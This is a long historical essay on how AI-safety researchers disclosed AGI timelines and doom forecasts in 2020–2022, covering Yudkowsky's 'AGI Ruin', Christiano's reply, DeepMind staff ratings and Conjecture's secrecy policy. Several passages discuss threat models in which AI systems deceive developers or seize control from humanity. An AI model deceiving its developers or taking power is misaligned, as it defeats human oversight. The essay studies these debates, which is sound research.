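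The staff member added that MIRI was making a general push to share its thinking, and told readers to expect more posts soon. This is the best available explanation for the timing of *AGI Ruin*. In both cases, the person responsible blamed a draft they couldn't get right. MIRI keeps its research secret by default, so it might have felt less pressure to finish its drafts.

### Christiano agrees about the danger

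Paul Christiano replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). It listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, mostly without arguing for the disagreements. The agreements would have alarmed most people outside the field. Christiano thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup. He also thought that no current alignment plan was especially likely to work without a lot of revision, and that many projects avoided the main difficulties. He endorsed Yudkowsky's advice to try to improve the log odds of success.

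On timing, Christiano said only that catastrophically risky systems "could plausibly exist soon". He expected no strong consensus that they could until they already posed a serious risk each year, and agreed that there might never be a fire alarm. A commenter took Christiano to give a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030, and wrote that most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky would survive if he gave 50% instead.

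He was more definite about speed. He thought the wider intellectual world greatly overestimated how long AI would take to go from having a large effect on the world to making it unrecognisable. He expected this to take years, not decades, and saw a real chance that it would take only months. People often called his view a "slow takeoff", but it was slow only compared with Yudkowsky's.

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about sudden jumps in AI capability. He expected AI systems to improve themselves by doing research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually. He thought that by the time they could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He also expected developers to train their systems continuously as these became more intelligent, so good behaviour would never have to carry over from safe tasks to dangerous ones in one huge leap.

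Christiano accepted that alignment had to work on the first critical try, but not that people could learn nothing useful beforehand. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating these two claims. This is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky had written that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Yudkowsky's later points suggest that much of this information would be useless, but Christiano had a strong answer to that. Researchers can deliberately study deception in weak systems. If they fail to solve it, they die whatever other problems come later, and if they solve it, they can then study those problems. The problems hidden behind deception therefore don't make survival much less likely than deception alone does, but only if researchers can tell when they have solved deception.

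Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research or showing people that unaligned AI was dangerous. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone else's computers could also impose a new world order, he argued, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political efforts to restrict AI were unlikely to succeed, but he gave them better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

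He also preferred to compare AI training to animal breeding rather than to human evolution, because developers can choose what to train for, while evolution was not aimed at making people friendly. If somebody had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, he thought, they would probably be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour. He accepted that breeding might stop working at a level far beyond current human abilities.

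Christiano's main objection was that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He argued that MIRI's failure to find a way to make an AI accept being shut down was little evidence that nobody could, because society had hardly worked on the problem. He also argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions were as good as Yudkowsky believed, Yudkowsky should be able to predict the near future better than people who did not share them. Christiano offered to make competing predictions.

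### How the disagreement about speed looks in 2026

The most detailed comparison of the two texts since then is *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which a LessWrong user called lc posted in April 2026. lc still agreed with most of Yudkowsky's points but thought Christiano's predictions had held up better over the four years. Christiano had expected developers to train AI systems on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, at first with a lot of human help. lc thought this described the AI of 2026 well. Models were already doing much of the work in AI research, but the sharp jump Yudkowsky expected had not happened.

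Commenters thought lc had exaggerated the gap between them. One believed that Christiano had lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and reported that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Another pointed out that steady progress can still cross a dangerous threshold, because a model slightly better than the last might be the first to deceive its developers successfully.

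lc also complained that Yudkowsky relied on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" without saying how powerful. This is a fair criticism, and it matters more than the missing year. Suppose a reader knew that AGI would arrive in 2030. They would still not know which system would be the first critical try, or whether researchers could get useful work out of the systems before it.

### Eight people at DeepMind

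On 12 August, members of one of the leading laboratories published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Eight members of the team had rated each of Yudkowsky's points, from agreement to disagreement, and added comments. The post did not attribute individual opinions to anyone, and warned that they were not the views of DeepMind as a whole. Its summary placed 29 of the 43 points in three groups:

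| Group | Number of points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. Some problems appear only in dangerous situations. |
| Most disagreement | 4 | A pivotal act is necessary. Worlds that survive already have a plan. |
| Most controversial within the team | 16 | The world can't just decide not to build AGI. Weak systems are not enough. AI will probably improve in fast jumps. |

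These ratings make the team look closer to Yudkowsky than it was. Respondents often agreed with a point as he had worded it but not with how much danger he thought it implied, and the post's writers regretted not asking for separate scores on the two. For example, several agreed that discovering an AI was planning to kill people would not show anyone how to build a safe one, but one of them added that the discovery would "*massively* change" the situation by transforming the debate about AI risk.

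Like Christiano, the team mostly rejected the pivotal act. One member expected a tiny group of people to want to build an extremely ambitious AGI, while the vast majority of the world would support not building it. On that view, the best use of AI would be to help people agree on restrictions. Another thought that Western AI companies could probably cooperate, and that this might buy enough time, "especially under short timelines". None of the respondents said how short they expected timelines to be. Two seem to have disagreed considerably about how fast AI would improve. One thought AI development and the world would get "very crazy very fast" once AI reached roughly human level, and the other doubted that fast improvements were likely.

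In 2019 Pace had complained that DeepMind's employees needed permission for any blog post about AI. Three years later, eight of them published their opinions on 43 arguments that AGI, their employer's main project, might kill everyone. This was arguably a bigger departure from the earlier silence than anything Yudkowsky disclosed in June, since he had been saying such things for months. One of the organisers later wrote that they had hoped other groups would run the same survey, but apparently none had, though a few people had asked for the template.

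### Was any of it new?

Yudkowsky said nothing new in June about when AGI would arrive, but some readers came away thinking it would be soon. A glowing review on LessWrong described *AGI Ruin* as a set of arguments that humanity would "literally go extinct soon". Yudkowsky had argued that humanity would go extinct, but not that this would happen soon. Readers could easily have inferred the timing from his urgent tone and his use of Facebook, DeepMind and GPT-3 as examples.

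The outlook wasn't new either, and specialists found little new in the reasons for it. Christiano thought the main contribution of *AGI Ruin* was "collecting up points that have been made in the past and ranting about them". He counted at least ten difficulties of similar importance in an earlier report by ARC, his research group, and thought about half of them overlapped with Yudkowsky's. A DeepMind respondent said they had often already written down the arguments they agreed with, and thought the list added little except that it "shocks people into action". Yudkowsky took the lack of an earlier list as a sign that nobody else could have written one. His critics were more persuasive here, since people who had made the same points elsewhere may not have wanted to write a list.

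Non-specialists read the list too. lc recalled that many people who were young and lived outside the Bay Area had used LessWrong mainly to read and write about rationality, and did not see all the arguments for doom in one place until 2022. MIRI had published Yudkowsky's "incredibly grim" assessment in November and he had repeated it in April, but lc remembered the list as the first time in many years that he had announced how much more pessimistic he had become. The mistake suggests that even a regular reader could miss or forget the transcripts. Christiano's reply also reached many of these readers, scoring 889 on LessWrong compared with about 950 for Yudkowsky's list. That probably mattered, because a reviewer thought most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano's position than to Yudkowsky's.

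Besides the date, Yudkowsky openly withheld which pivotal act he would advocate. He wrote that every pivotal act anyone knew of was outside the range of ideas people would discuss seriously. He had therefore chosen destroying all GPUs as an example of roughly the right size, so that if anybody objected he could truthfully say he did not advocate it. On 14 June somebody asked on LessWrong what the other pivotal acts were.

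## What Conjecture and others still withheld in 2022

In the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky was predicting doom without giving a date. On 8 April, the same week as the retracted call for a fire alarm, Conjecture, a new alignment company in London, announced that it expected AGI soon and would keep its research private unless it decided otherwise (Conjecture 2022). Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded it with money from technology investors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX. Many of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and released them for anyone to use.

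### What the founders said about timelines

Conjecture wrote in its announcement, "We default to short timelines," but gave no year. It also accepted the scaling hypothesis and thought the first AGI would probably use modern machine-learning methods. It mentioned its timelines as casually as its location, whereas the people Pace described in 2019 had lowered their voices to say much less.

Leahy was more specific in an interview after the launch, saying that no other real organisation was fully committed to five-year timelines and that Conjecture took them completely seriously. He said that even a 30% chance of AGI within five years would be enough to act on, because preparing for it required many things that nobody was doing.

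As a rough argument for his view, he also suggested imagining the world as a horror film and asking when the audience would start to wonder why the characters weren't screaming. He thought GPT-3 and DALL-E had passed that point. A LessWrong reader objected that an audience in the 1970s might have screamed at SHRDLU, an early program that appeared to understand English, though little came of it for decades. The reader was right that this tests what frightens people, not how close AGI is. But he could give this reason for a short timeline without revealing anything that would help someone build AI.

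The founders' timelines also affected how they raised money. In *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a question-and-answer thread on LessWrong that weekend, someone asked why an alignment group needed products when charitable funders had plenty to give. Leahy answered that the founders had wanted a roughly eight-figure investment as soon as possible, which those funders rarely offered. They might well have chosen differently if their timelines had been longer and venture capital had come with more conditions.

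Another questioner noted that Conjecture's website called it "an artificial general intelligence company" and asked how a new AGI company would avoid making the race worse. Leahy called the wording overzealous and promised to change it. He admitted that he had no concrete proposal for convincing other companies that Conjecture was not competing with them, beyond saying so and acting accordingly. He evidently worried less about saying that AGI was near than about seeming to want to build it first.

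### The policy of July 2022

The launch announcement had described Conjecture's research as "non-disclosure-by-default", the phrase MIRI had used in 2018. On 29 July Conjecture published its secrecy rules as the *Internal Infohazard Policy*, but left out the details of how it kept its information secure. It wanted outsiders to hold it to the rules, and hoped that organisations with similar rules would find it easier to trust each other with secrets.

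Leahy thought serious work on aligning existing kinds of AI was almost guaranteed to turn up ways to make them more capable. Models are often less useful than they could be because they don't do what their users want, so fixing that can make them more powerful. By his account, this had already happened at EleutherAI, which had found at least two such advances before anyone else and kept them quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google researchers published the same idea in January 2022.

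The policy sorts every project into one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know about it | What it takes to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only people on a written list | Everyone on the project agrees, and so does the company's infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other laboratory | Everyone on the project agrees, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
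| Public | Anyone | Nothing, though staff should still use discretion |

Leahy was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. A project that could conceivably make AI more capable was to start out secret. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and two other alignment researchers as the trusted outsiders, but had not yet confirmed anyone. Any employee or founder who leaked on purpose would lose their job. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would judge the case.

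Conjecture used arithmetic to explain why it wanted to keep secrets even from most of its own staff. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 will is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. That chance is 74% if each person is 99% likely to keep them, and 4% if each is 90% likely. If only five people know the secrets, each with a 95% chance of keeping them, the chance that all five will is about 77%. The calculation assumes that each person's discretion is independent of the others', but its point is the same as that of Yudkowsky's remark about 150 employees and a beer.

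Conjecture also didn't want its staff to suffer for being cautious. Leahy had heard that DeepMind's safety researchers wanted to keep the Chinchilla result private and met strong resistance from colleagues who wanted to publish. This was hearsay, but a written rule could help in such a dispute, because a researcher who can point to a rule doesn't have to seem alarmist.

The policy had drawbacks. Conjecture warned that secrecy could be emotionally hard on its employees, because most were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues and mainly talked about work. It advised them not to tell romantic partners what they were working on. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, predicted that waiting for outside reviewers would turn days into months. The commenter also thought Leahy would struggle to plan if nobody else knew all the secrets, and suggested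 that two people should know them all.

### Whether the policy covered dates

The policy applies only to "direct infohazards related to AGI Capabilities", and Conjecture stressed that it did not cover information that was merely bad for the company's reputation. It gave five examples of what staff should presume to be hazardous:

- Code that trains neural networks faster.
- A new technique for doing so.
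- A new theory that leads to such techniques.
- The fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for this purpose.
- The fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

The list does not mention dates, and in the same post Conjecture wrote that "We are not many years off from AGI". So an employee could apparently tell anyone that they expected AGI by 2030. The policy roughly matched the distinction between dates and reasons that a LessWrong commenter had made in October 2021.

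The last two examples concern techniques that anyone can already read about, but Conjecture included them because they draw attention to the ideas. Suppose an employee expects AGI soon because the company tried a published method and found that it works very well. They can say when they expect AGI, but they can't give their best evidence. One reader asked what policy Conjecture would recommend to someone who needed to convince a friend that timelines were short. Under Conjecture's rules, its own staff would have to rely on general arguments, such as the horror-film one, or on other people's published results.

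Leahy had made a similar distinction for language models. He thought the main danger of GPT-3 came from people learning that such models were possible and that scaling worked. OpenAI had revealed this in 2020, so he thought releasing EleutherAI's models had done little further harm and had helped safety researchers. It is a little odd that the same reasoning didn't make him more cautious about announcing that AGI was near. He may have thought the people who mattered already knew, since he said everyone at the leading laboratories had quickly understood the importance of GPT-3.

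The company also withheld some of its thinking about safety. When asked in the April question session whether tools for understanding today's models would work on more general systems, Leahy said he expected so, but that explaining why might be hazardous, and that he would put the explanation through an internal review. riceissa, whose question in 2019 had prompted Pace's account of the silence, later asked about the outcome of the review and got no reply. Other alignment researchers could have used the explanation or found a mistake in it.

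Conjecture's staff had to be honest about the policy's existence if asked directly. They could say that they were hiding things and why, which was more than many people had told Pace. But Conjecture advised them to avoid implying that infohazards existed, usually by talking about other work instead. Ideally, people outside the secret projects would not know how many there were.

### Few followers, and a question two weeks before ChatGPT

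On 23 November 2022, Conjecture reported on the policy's reception in *A retrospective after 8 months of work*. Many people and organisations had praised the policy, but no other organisation had publicly adopted anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Meanwhile, AI companies had kept releasing more capable systems.

Conjecture had also become more hopeful about persuading people outside the field. It had found that many experienced machine-learning researchers had never heard a strong technical argument for alignment. Although Conjecture advertised its short timelines, it still called such conversations "particularly sensitive", because they might make somebody more enthusiastic about building powerful AI.

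People had been asking for a common rule on infohazards for years. LessWrong's *information hazards* page lists a September 2020 post in which the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for an infohazard policy for AI, and a post from 15 July 2022 in which Yudkowsky asked people to stop using "infohazard" for information that endangers everyone if it spreads. Two weeks later, Conjecture acknowledged in a post that the word had two meanings, then used it in the sense Yudkowsky had objected to. Both Kosoy and Yudkowsky had given feedback on Conjecture's post.

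On 15 November 2022, fifteen days before ChatGPT's release, a LessWrong user asked, "What is our current best infohazard policy for AGI (safety) research?" The question scored 12 points, compared with 68 for Kosoy's post, and drew very little discussion. One person thought the community had no established standard because protecting infohazards requires a kind of censorship, which conflicts with the community's commitment to seeking the truth.

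The discussion also turned to Conjecture's policy, but the policy did not satisfy the person looking for guidance, who wanted help deciding whether a particular idea was hazardous, and why. Apart from its five examples, the policy only described a process, and it seemed to leave the decision to project leaders and the coordinator. The person wondered whether Conjecture had written down its real criteria and was keeping those secret as well.

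This was a fair complaint. Under Conjecture's policy, employees know whom to ask, but independent researchers have no coordinator. They faced much the same problem Vaniver and others had discussed in 2019, and would have had to settle it alone or by asking friends.

### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic withheld a working chatbot, Claude. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company said it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to customers once the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. Journalists later reported that Anthropic had finished training the model in the summer, wanted to test it further, and feared that a release would set off a race. The two dates may refer to different stages of the work.

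Anthropic gave its explanation only after ChatGPT's release, when having been first and held back made the company look good. The explanation is still believable, because Anthropic also said that it generally avoided publishing capabilities work so as not to speed up progress, and it gave up months in which it could have had the market for such a chatbot largely to itself.

In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a long paper on how to train a helpful and harmless assistant using people's ratings of its answers, with examples of its conversations. A specialist could learn from it that such chatbots worked and roughly how to make one, but Anthropic did not let the public talk to its own. Publishing the method while withholding the chatbot makes sense if the worry is attention, because many more people will try a chatbot than will read a technical paper. But this could delay the attention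 only until another company released something similar, which OpenAI did at the end of November.

### Brundage's case for talking about timelines less

In July 2022 Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, gave reasons unrelated to any danger for spending less time on timelines. In his EA Forum post *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, he accepted that timelines matter in principle, for example to someone deciding whether to act now or build skills for later. But he thought the discussion had already delivered much of its value by getting people to treat AGI this century as a serious possibility. He also doubted that more research would change many people's minds, even when it should.

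The following month, Cotra moved her median estimate ten years earlier, mainly because of further thought and conversations. This gave some reason to doubt his second point, but she had already spent years on the question, so she was not a typical reader.

Conjecture's decision about funding did depend on timelines, but it also partly supports Brundage's argument. Leahy thought a 30% chance of AGI within five years was enough to act on, so refining that number to 25% or 35% would not have changed his plans. A reader who put the chance at 1% might have changed theirs a great deal after hearing his reasons. Brundage's argument is therefore strongest for people who were already working on AI risk and spent time comparing median forecasts, and much weaker for machine-learning researchers, whose forecasts still put AGI decades away.

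## What the cases share, and which explanations fit the dates

Members of the community made their main disclosures in eleven texts or series of texts between September 2020 and September 2022:

| When | Who and what | For whom | What it disclosed | Stated reason for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Cotra, *Draft report on AI timelines* | LessWrong readers | Date, reasons | To get feedback |
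| March 2021 | Kokotajlo, "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" | LessWrong readers | Reasons | Part of his research on timelines |
| July to autumn 2021 | Karnofsky, "The Most Important Century" | Educated outsiders | Date, reasons | Too few people were paying attention |
| August 2021 | Kokotajlo, "What 2026 looks like" | LessWrong readers | Forecasts up to 2026, but no date for AGI | To get feedback before writing about 2027 |
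| November 2021 to March 2022 | MIRI's conversations | Readers of both forums | Outlook, reasons | Its own plan had failed and it wanted more candid discussion |
| 1 April 2022 | Yudkowsky, "Death with Dignity" | LessWrong readers | Outlook, call to act | Trying not to cause panic had not helped |
| 8 April 2022 | Not Relevant, the call for a fire alarm | EA's leaders, through LessWrong | Date, call to act | To coordinate people who already agreed |
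| April and July 2022 | Conjecture, launch and secrecy policy | LessWrong readers | Rough date | So that outsiders could hold it to its rules |
| 5 June 2022 | Yudkowsky, "AGI Ruin" | Readers of both forums | Outlook, reasons | Nobody else had written such a list |
| August 2022 | Cotra, two-year update | LessWrong readers | Date, reasons | Her 2020 forecast no longer matched her views |
| September 2022 | FTX Future Fund, prize announcement | Anyone who could change its mind | Date, outlook | To find arguments against its forecasts |

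Yudkowsky and MIRI repeatedly predicted catastrophe but came no closer to a date than Soares's 85% chance of AGI by 2070 and Yudkowsky's phrase "well before 2050". Cotra and Karnofsky gave probabilities for several dates but said much less about whether people would survive. Only the FTX Future Fund gave numbers for both timing and survival.

People who expected AGI later were also more willing to name a year. Cotra, Karnofsky and the fund all put even odds at 2040 or later. Kokotajlo's median was about 2029, but he ended his story in 2026. In *AI Timelines*, a collection of his Alignment Forum posts, he wrote that he had planned a post giving his overall view but had changed his mind, and that people could ask him for it. The exceptions were Leahy, who spoke of five years in an interview, and the anonymous writer who called for a fire alarm. These are too few people to prove much, but we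 would expect this pattern if short timelines were more embarrassing to admit or seemed more dangerous to reveal.

In a question posted to the EA Forum on 19 April, *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, Gaensbauer (2022) wrote that several hundred people in EA seemed to have become convinced over the previous year that AGI was much closer than previously forecast. Gaensbauer had read the opinions of dozens of them, and almost none gave a number, so they might have meant two years or 20.

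The first reply listed forecasts that were already public. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, expected it in 10 to 20 years. Christiano had given a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. In April 2022, a determined reader could find forecasts with dates, but the people announcing short timelines on the forums rarely gave any.

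Some people had named dates openly before Cotra's report. In August 2020 Amanda Ngo, Kokotajlo and Pace, in *Forecasting Thread*, asked LessWrong users to post their timelines as probability distributions. Explaining the forecast was optional and earned "extra credit". A commenter on Taylor's essay had proposed a similar separation of forecasts from reasons in 2019. Pace had described the silence about timelines later that year, before helping to start the thread.

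Nearly all of this writing was for people who already read the forums, with Karnofsky's the main exception. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes forum posts, semi-public manuscripts and instant messages as ordinary ways for alignment researchers to share ideas quickly, though they make the field hard for newcomers to follow. Cotra's shared folder and MIRI's chat logs were thus familiar formats, but MIRI changed the practice by letting strangers read its logs.

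### Counting the posts

LessWrong's *AI Timelines* page lists posts about when AI will reach various milestones. Of the first 172 posts on the list, 76 date from between January 2019 and the release of ChatGPT:

| Period | Posts | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to the announcement of GPT-3 (29 May 2020) | 8 | 0.5 |
| From then to the end of 2020 | 18 | 2.5 |
| 2021 | 17 | 1.4 |
| January to March 2022 | 6 | 2.0 |
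| April to November 2022 | 27 | 3.4 |

By these figures, discussion of timelines jumped after GPT-3, fell back in 2021 and reached a new high after April 2022. The first jump may be partly an illusion, because LessWrong had the tag by the end of July 2020 and whoever went back to add it to older posts may have missed some. The list also continues well beyond these posts and isn't in date order, so a full count could give different proportions.

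The forum as a whole posted about timelines less often in 2021 than in late 2020, although several of the main disclosures came that year. Eleven of the year's 17 posts were by Kokotajlo or came from MIRI's staff and the discussions they published. A handful of people were saying much more than before.

Counts like these can show when people took up a subject, but not how openly they discussed it. A post arguing that timelines hardly matter for alignment adds as much to the total as Cotra's update. "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin" are not among the 172, presumably because neither is mainly about timing.

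Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" has 625 points on LessWrong, compared with 215 for Cotra's draft report and 160 for Yudkowsky's dialogue attacking that report. But readers can vote on a post years after it appears, and some of Kokotajlo's points probably came from people who already knew how well his story had done.

LessWrong's own staff noticed a surge in posts about AI in 2022. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, which a team member posted around the beginning of October 2022, reported that none of the site's six main topics had made up more than 30% of posts in 2021. From April 2022, posts about AI multiplied, while the number on other topics, including rationality, stayed about the same.

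Other sites changed later. Gizmodo's *The moment the AI hype cycle really kicked in* (2025) reports that the number of AI stories reaching the top ten on Hacker News, a technology site, rose from 89 in the last quarter of 2022 to 174 in the next. *EA EDA looking at Forum trends across 2023* found that AI safety became the most frequent topic on the EA Forum only in March 2023. Topic counts there are harder to compare over time because users attached an average of 1.6 topics to each post in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023. Still, LessWrong's surge began almost eight months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused it.

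The community was also growing. Kirchner and colleagues counted fewer than 20 articles on alignment in 2017 and more than 400 a year by 2022, on the Alignment Forum and a preprint server combined. The Alignment Forum opened only in 2018, so some of the increase reflects a new place to publish. They found an apparent drop in preprints after 2019 but suspected that their collection had missed recent papers. When they used a program to search for similar papers, the drop turned into growth. Their figures cover alignment research in general, but if the number of researchers rises many times over, posts about timelines will rise too, even if nobody becomes more candid.

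Sociologists of science have studied how the community holds together more than what it disclosed. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions bind several overlapping groups into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from their study that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Pace made a similar complaint in 2019 about people copying the beliefs of leaders. This reliance on trust suggests that others would quickly follow once a few trusted people spoke, as they did in April 2022, but it doesn't explain why those few began.

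### What new AI results can explain

The models of spring 2022 came too late to have started the change. Six of the eleven disclosures, including Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", appeared before Google announced PaLM. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper reached LessWrong on 31 March, the day before Yudkowsky's post, but he had been talking about dying with dignity since the previous September.

GPT-3 is a better candidate. Jones wrote his overhang post in direct response to it, the forecasting thread followed within three months, and Kokotajlo built his thought experiment around a trillionfold larger version. GPT-3 does not explain Cotra's report, because Cotra began it around May 2019, three months after OpenAI released GPT-2, and had mostly finished it by July 2020. It also does not explain MIRI's timing, because MIRI published its first transcript a year and a half after GPT-3 appeared.

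In 2021 even good forecasters did not expect what was coming. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which the journalist Kelsey Piper helped to write, describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in the middle of that year. He asked superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, how well the best AI would do on two sets of problems by June 2022:

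| Test | Score when the forecasters predicted | Their forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH, competition problems | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

Steinhardt's forecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress. So Karnofsky and Kokotajlo were not following a general shift towards earlier dates when they published that summer. By the same measure, anyone who shortened their timeline in 2022 had good evidence for doing so.

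Those results did speed things up. The call for a fire alarm came in response to a single week of announcements, and within months of offering his bets, Barnett had to lower his odds of winning them. But the MATH score came at the end of June, after both of Yudkowsky's posts, and Cotra said that thinking and conversation had changed her mind more than events had.

Machine-learning researchers could read the same papers, but most did not conclude that AGI might be near. When AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed them in mid-2022, they expected it to be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, which ChatGPT could do within months. New results seem to have persuaded people who already thought AGI might be near, or who spent their time among people who did.

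### MIRI's failed plan

The explanation with the most direct support from the people involved is that MIRI's main research had largely failed. MIRI told readers this in December 2020 and published the first transcript eleven months later. Its staff gave the failure as a reason for speaking, and Yudkowsky made a similar point in April 2022 when he wrote that there were no plans left that a panic could disrupt.

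Losing confidence in its plan also helps to explain what MIRI disclosed. A group in that position has reason to revise its estimate of the chance of survival, but not its estimate of when AGI will arrive. MIRI accordingly published its outlook and kept its dates vague.

The explanation doesn't fit the other cases. Cotra and Karnofsky had no secret research programme to lose faith in and, as far as anyone has said, neither did Kokotajlo. Conjecture is close to a counterexample, because it announced its short timelines while starting a new programme of private research. MIRI's failure also only partly explains the eleven-month delay, since its staff weren't sure why they had never tried publishing chat logs.

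Some readers lost faith only after the disclosure. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one recalled that "Death with Dignity" had led them to something like giving up faith in MIRI. They stopped believing that MIRI was working on a plan to solve the problem and concluded that they would have to take responsibility for it themselves. Such readers had a reason to start writing about AI in the spring of 2022 that didn't depend on what Google had announced that week.

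Another participant in that discussion thought MIRI had simply changed course when it should have followed the post with an open inquiry into what had gone wrong. Somebody suggested that Yudkowsky had written the post to provoke such an inquiry. The reply was that this would be a strange aim for MIRI's founder and main decision-maker, who had long favoured secrecy. The reply seems right, because he wrote mostly about how readers should behave from then on and very little about MIRI's past decisions.

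### What the laboratories already knew

If the leading companies already thought AGI was near, staying silent on a forum could not keep the idea from them. The moderator who promoted Jones's post in July 2020 reasoned partly this way. So did the LessWrong commenter who said in October 2021 that the horse had left the barn, and Leahy when he defended the release of EleutherAI's models. The forecasts in the reply to Gaensbauer support this reasoning for DeepMind, since a blog post naming 2030 would not have alerted Legg to the possibility of AGI.

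But people had feared a race that included governments and other companies, and Legg's opinion is little evidence about those. Not everyone who spoke openly accepted the argument, either. In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky still wanted laboratories to publish less, and that December he said he would not have mentioned a technique he thought promising. Conjecture wanted its staff to hide even their interest in published methods.

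None of the authors or groups in the table gave "they already know" as the main reason for publishing. The belief removes an objection to speaking but isn't itself a reason to speak, which may be why people held it for two years before the forums filled with such posts. It probably mattered most to people who had some other reason to write and needed to satisfy themselves that it was safe.

### Finished reports, new money and abandoned drafts

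Open Philanthropy's disclosures closely followed its research schedule. Cotra posted her report about two months after finishing most of it. The EA Forum's *AI forecasting* page dates Tom Davidson's report, on how often ambitious research goals succeed, to 25 March 2021. Karnofsky drew on both reports when he began his series that July. The time the work took is enough to explain the order in which the foundation published its views, though Yudkowsky later disputed how it had reached them.

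Karnofsky complained that the subject got too little attention and investment, which seems enough to explain why he then rewrote the reports for outsiders. The schedule does not explain that decision.

By 2022 the field was mainly short of people. One commenter on *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* said that Open Philanthropy and FTX were both open to "injecting huge amounts of funding" but largely lacked places to put it. A software engineer with a family in a remote area replied that this hardly helped them, because they would have to start a new career, probably move, and surely take a pay cut. Funders who had money but too few places to put it had good reason to explain why the work was urgent.

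The recruitment explanation fits the FTX Future Fund's prize and Cotra's expectation in August 2022 that she would express urgency more forcefully. It fits Yudkowsky badly, since he had said that more money would mostly produce low-quality work, and his April post put some students off the field. If the explanation depends on FTX's money, it also can't account for much of 2021, because Ahmed and colleagues describe that money as entering the field on a large scale in 2022.

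Earlier recruitment may also help explain the April surge in posts. The LessWrong staff member thought that programmes such as SERI MATS and Refine, which brought new people into alignment research, had begun to show results at about that time. Many of the new posts may have come from people who had recently joined and were writing to orient themselves, not to recruit others.

Several texts appeared because their writers gave up trying to write better ones. Kokotajlo left 2027 out of his story, Yudkowsky settled for a list of rants, and MIRI published chat logs and an old document instead of polished essays. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a draft went unpublished because the writer feared publishing it would be hazardous or because it was hard to finish. Some of what Pace took for secrecy in 2019 may have been unfinished work, but that cannot explain the explicit advice he reported.

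Open Philanthropy and MIRI therefore seem to have begun speaking openly for separate reasons, about a year apart, with the foundation mostly estimating when AGI would arrive and MIRI describing how it was likely to turn out. Yudkowsky's dialogue of December 2021 brought the two arguments together, and the models announced the following spring gave both a much larger audience.

### Stigma, and what people remember

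The dates suggest that short timelines became respectable late, and partly because people had already spoken openly about them. The LessWrong staff member thought that Yudkowsky's two posts, together with PaLM and DALL-E 2, "threw a brick through the overton window", meaning that they suddenly widened the range of opinions people would take seriously. This was a guess about the cause, but the writer made it only about six months after the events and could see the flow of posts on the site.

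If the guess is right, weaker stigma can help explain Cotra's update and why eight DeepMind employees published their opinions in August 2022. It can't explain Cotra's first report, Karnofsky's series or MIRI's transcripts. In 2021, Kokotajlo was still describing short timelines as stigmatised, and in August 2022 a commenter thanked Cotra for being more specific than they had the courage to be.

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board during its 2023 crisis, recalled in 2025 that before ChatGPT it was a bold claim that anything like human-level AI might arrive in the first half of the century. She said people with "short timelines" thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. She cited a 2016 post, apparently Karnofsky's, that took 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% by 2036.

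Cotra's 2020 forecast might have counted as "short" in Toner's usage, while Kokotajlo had wanted to call anything over 20 years "long". Outsiders therefore learned less from the same word than colleagues did. Toner was writing from memory about a debate that had since changed a lot, so her account is better evidence of how the debate felt to people in AI policy than of what forum users meant by the term. One reader of her post doubted that opinion outside technology circles had moved so far. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a roomful of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed.

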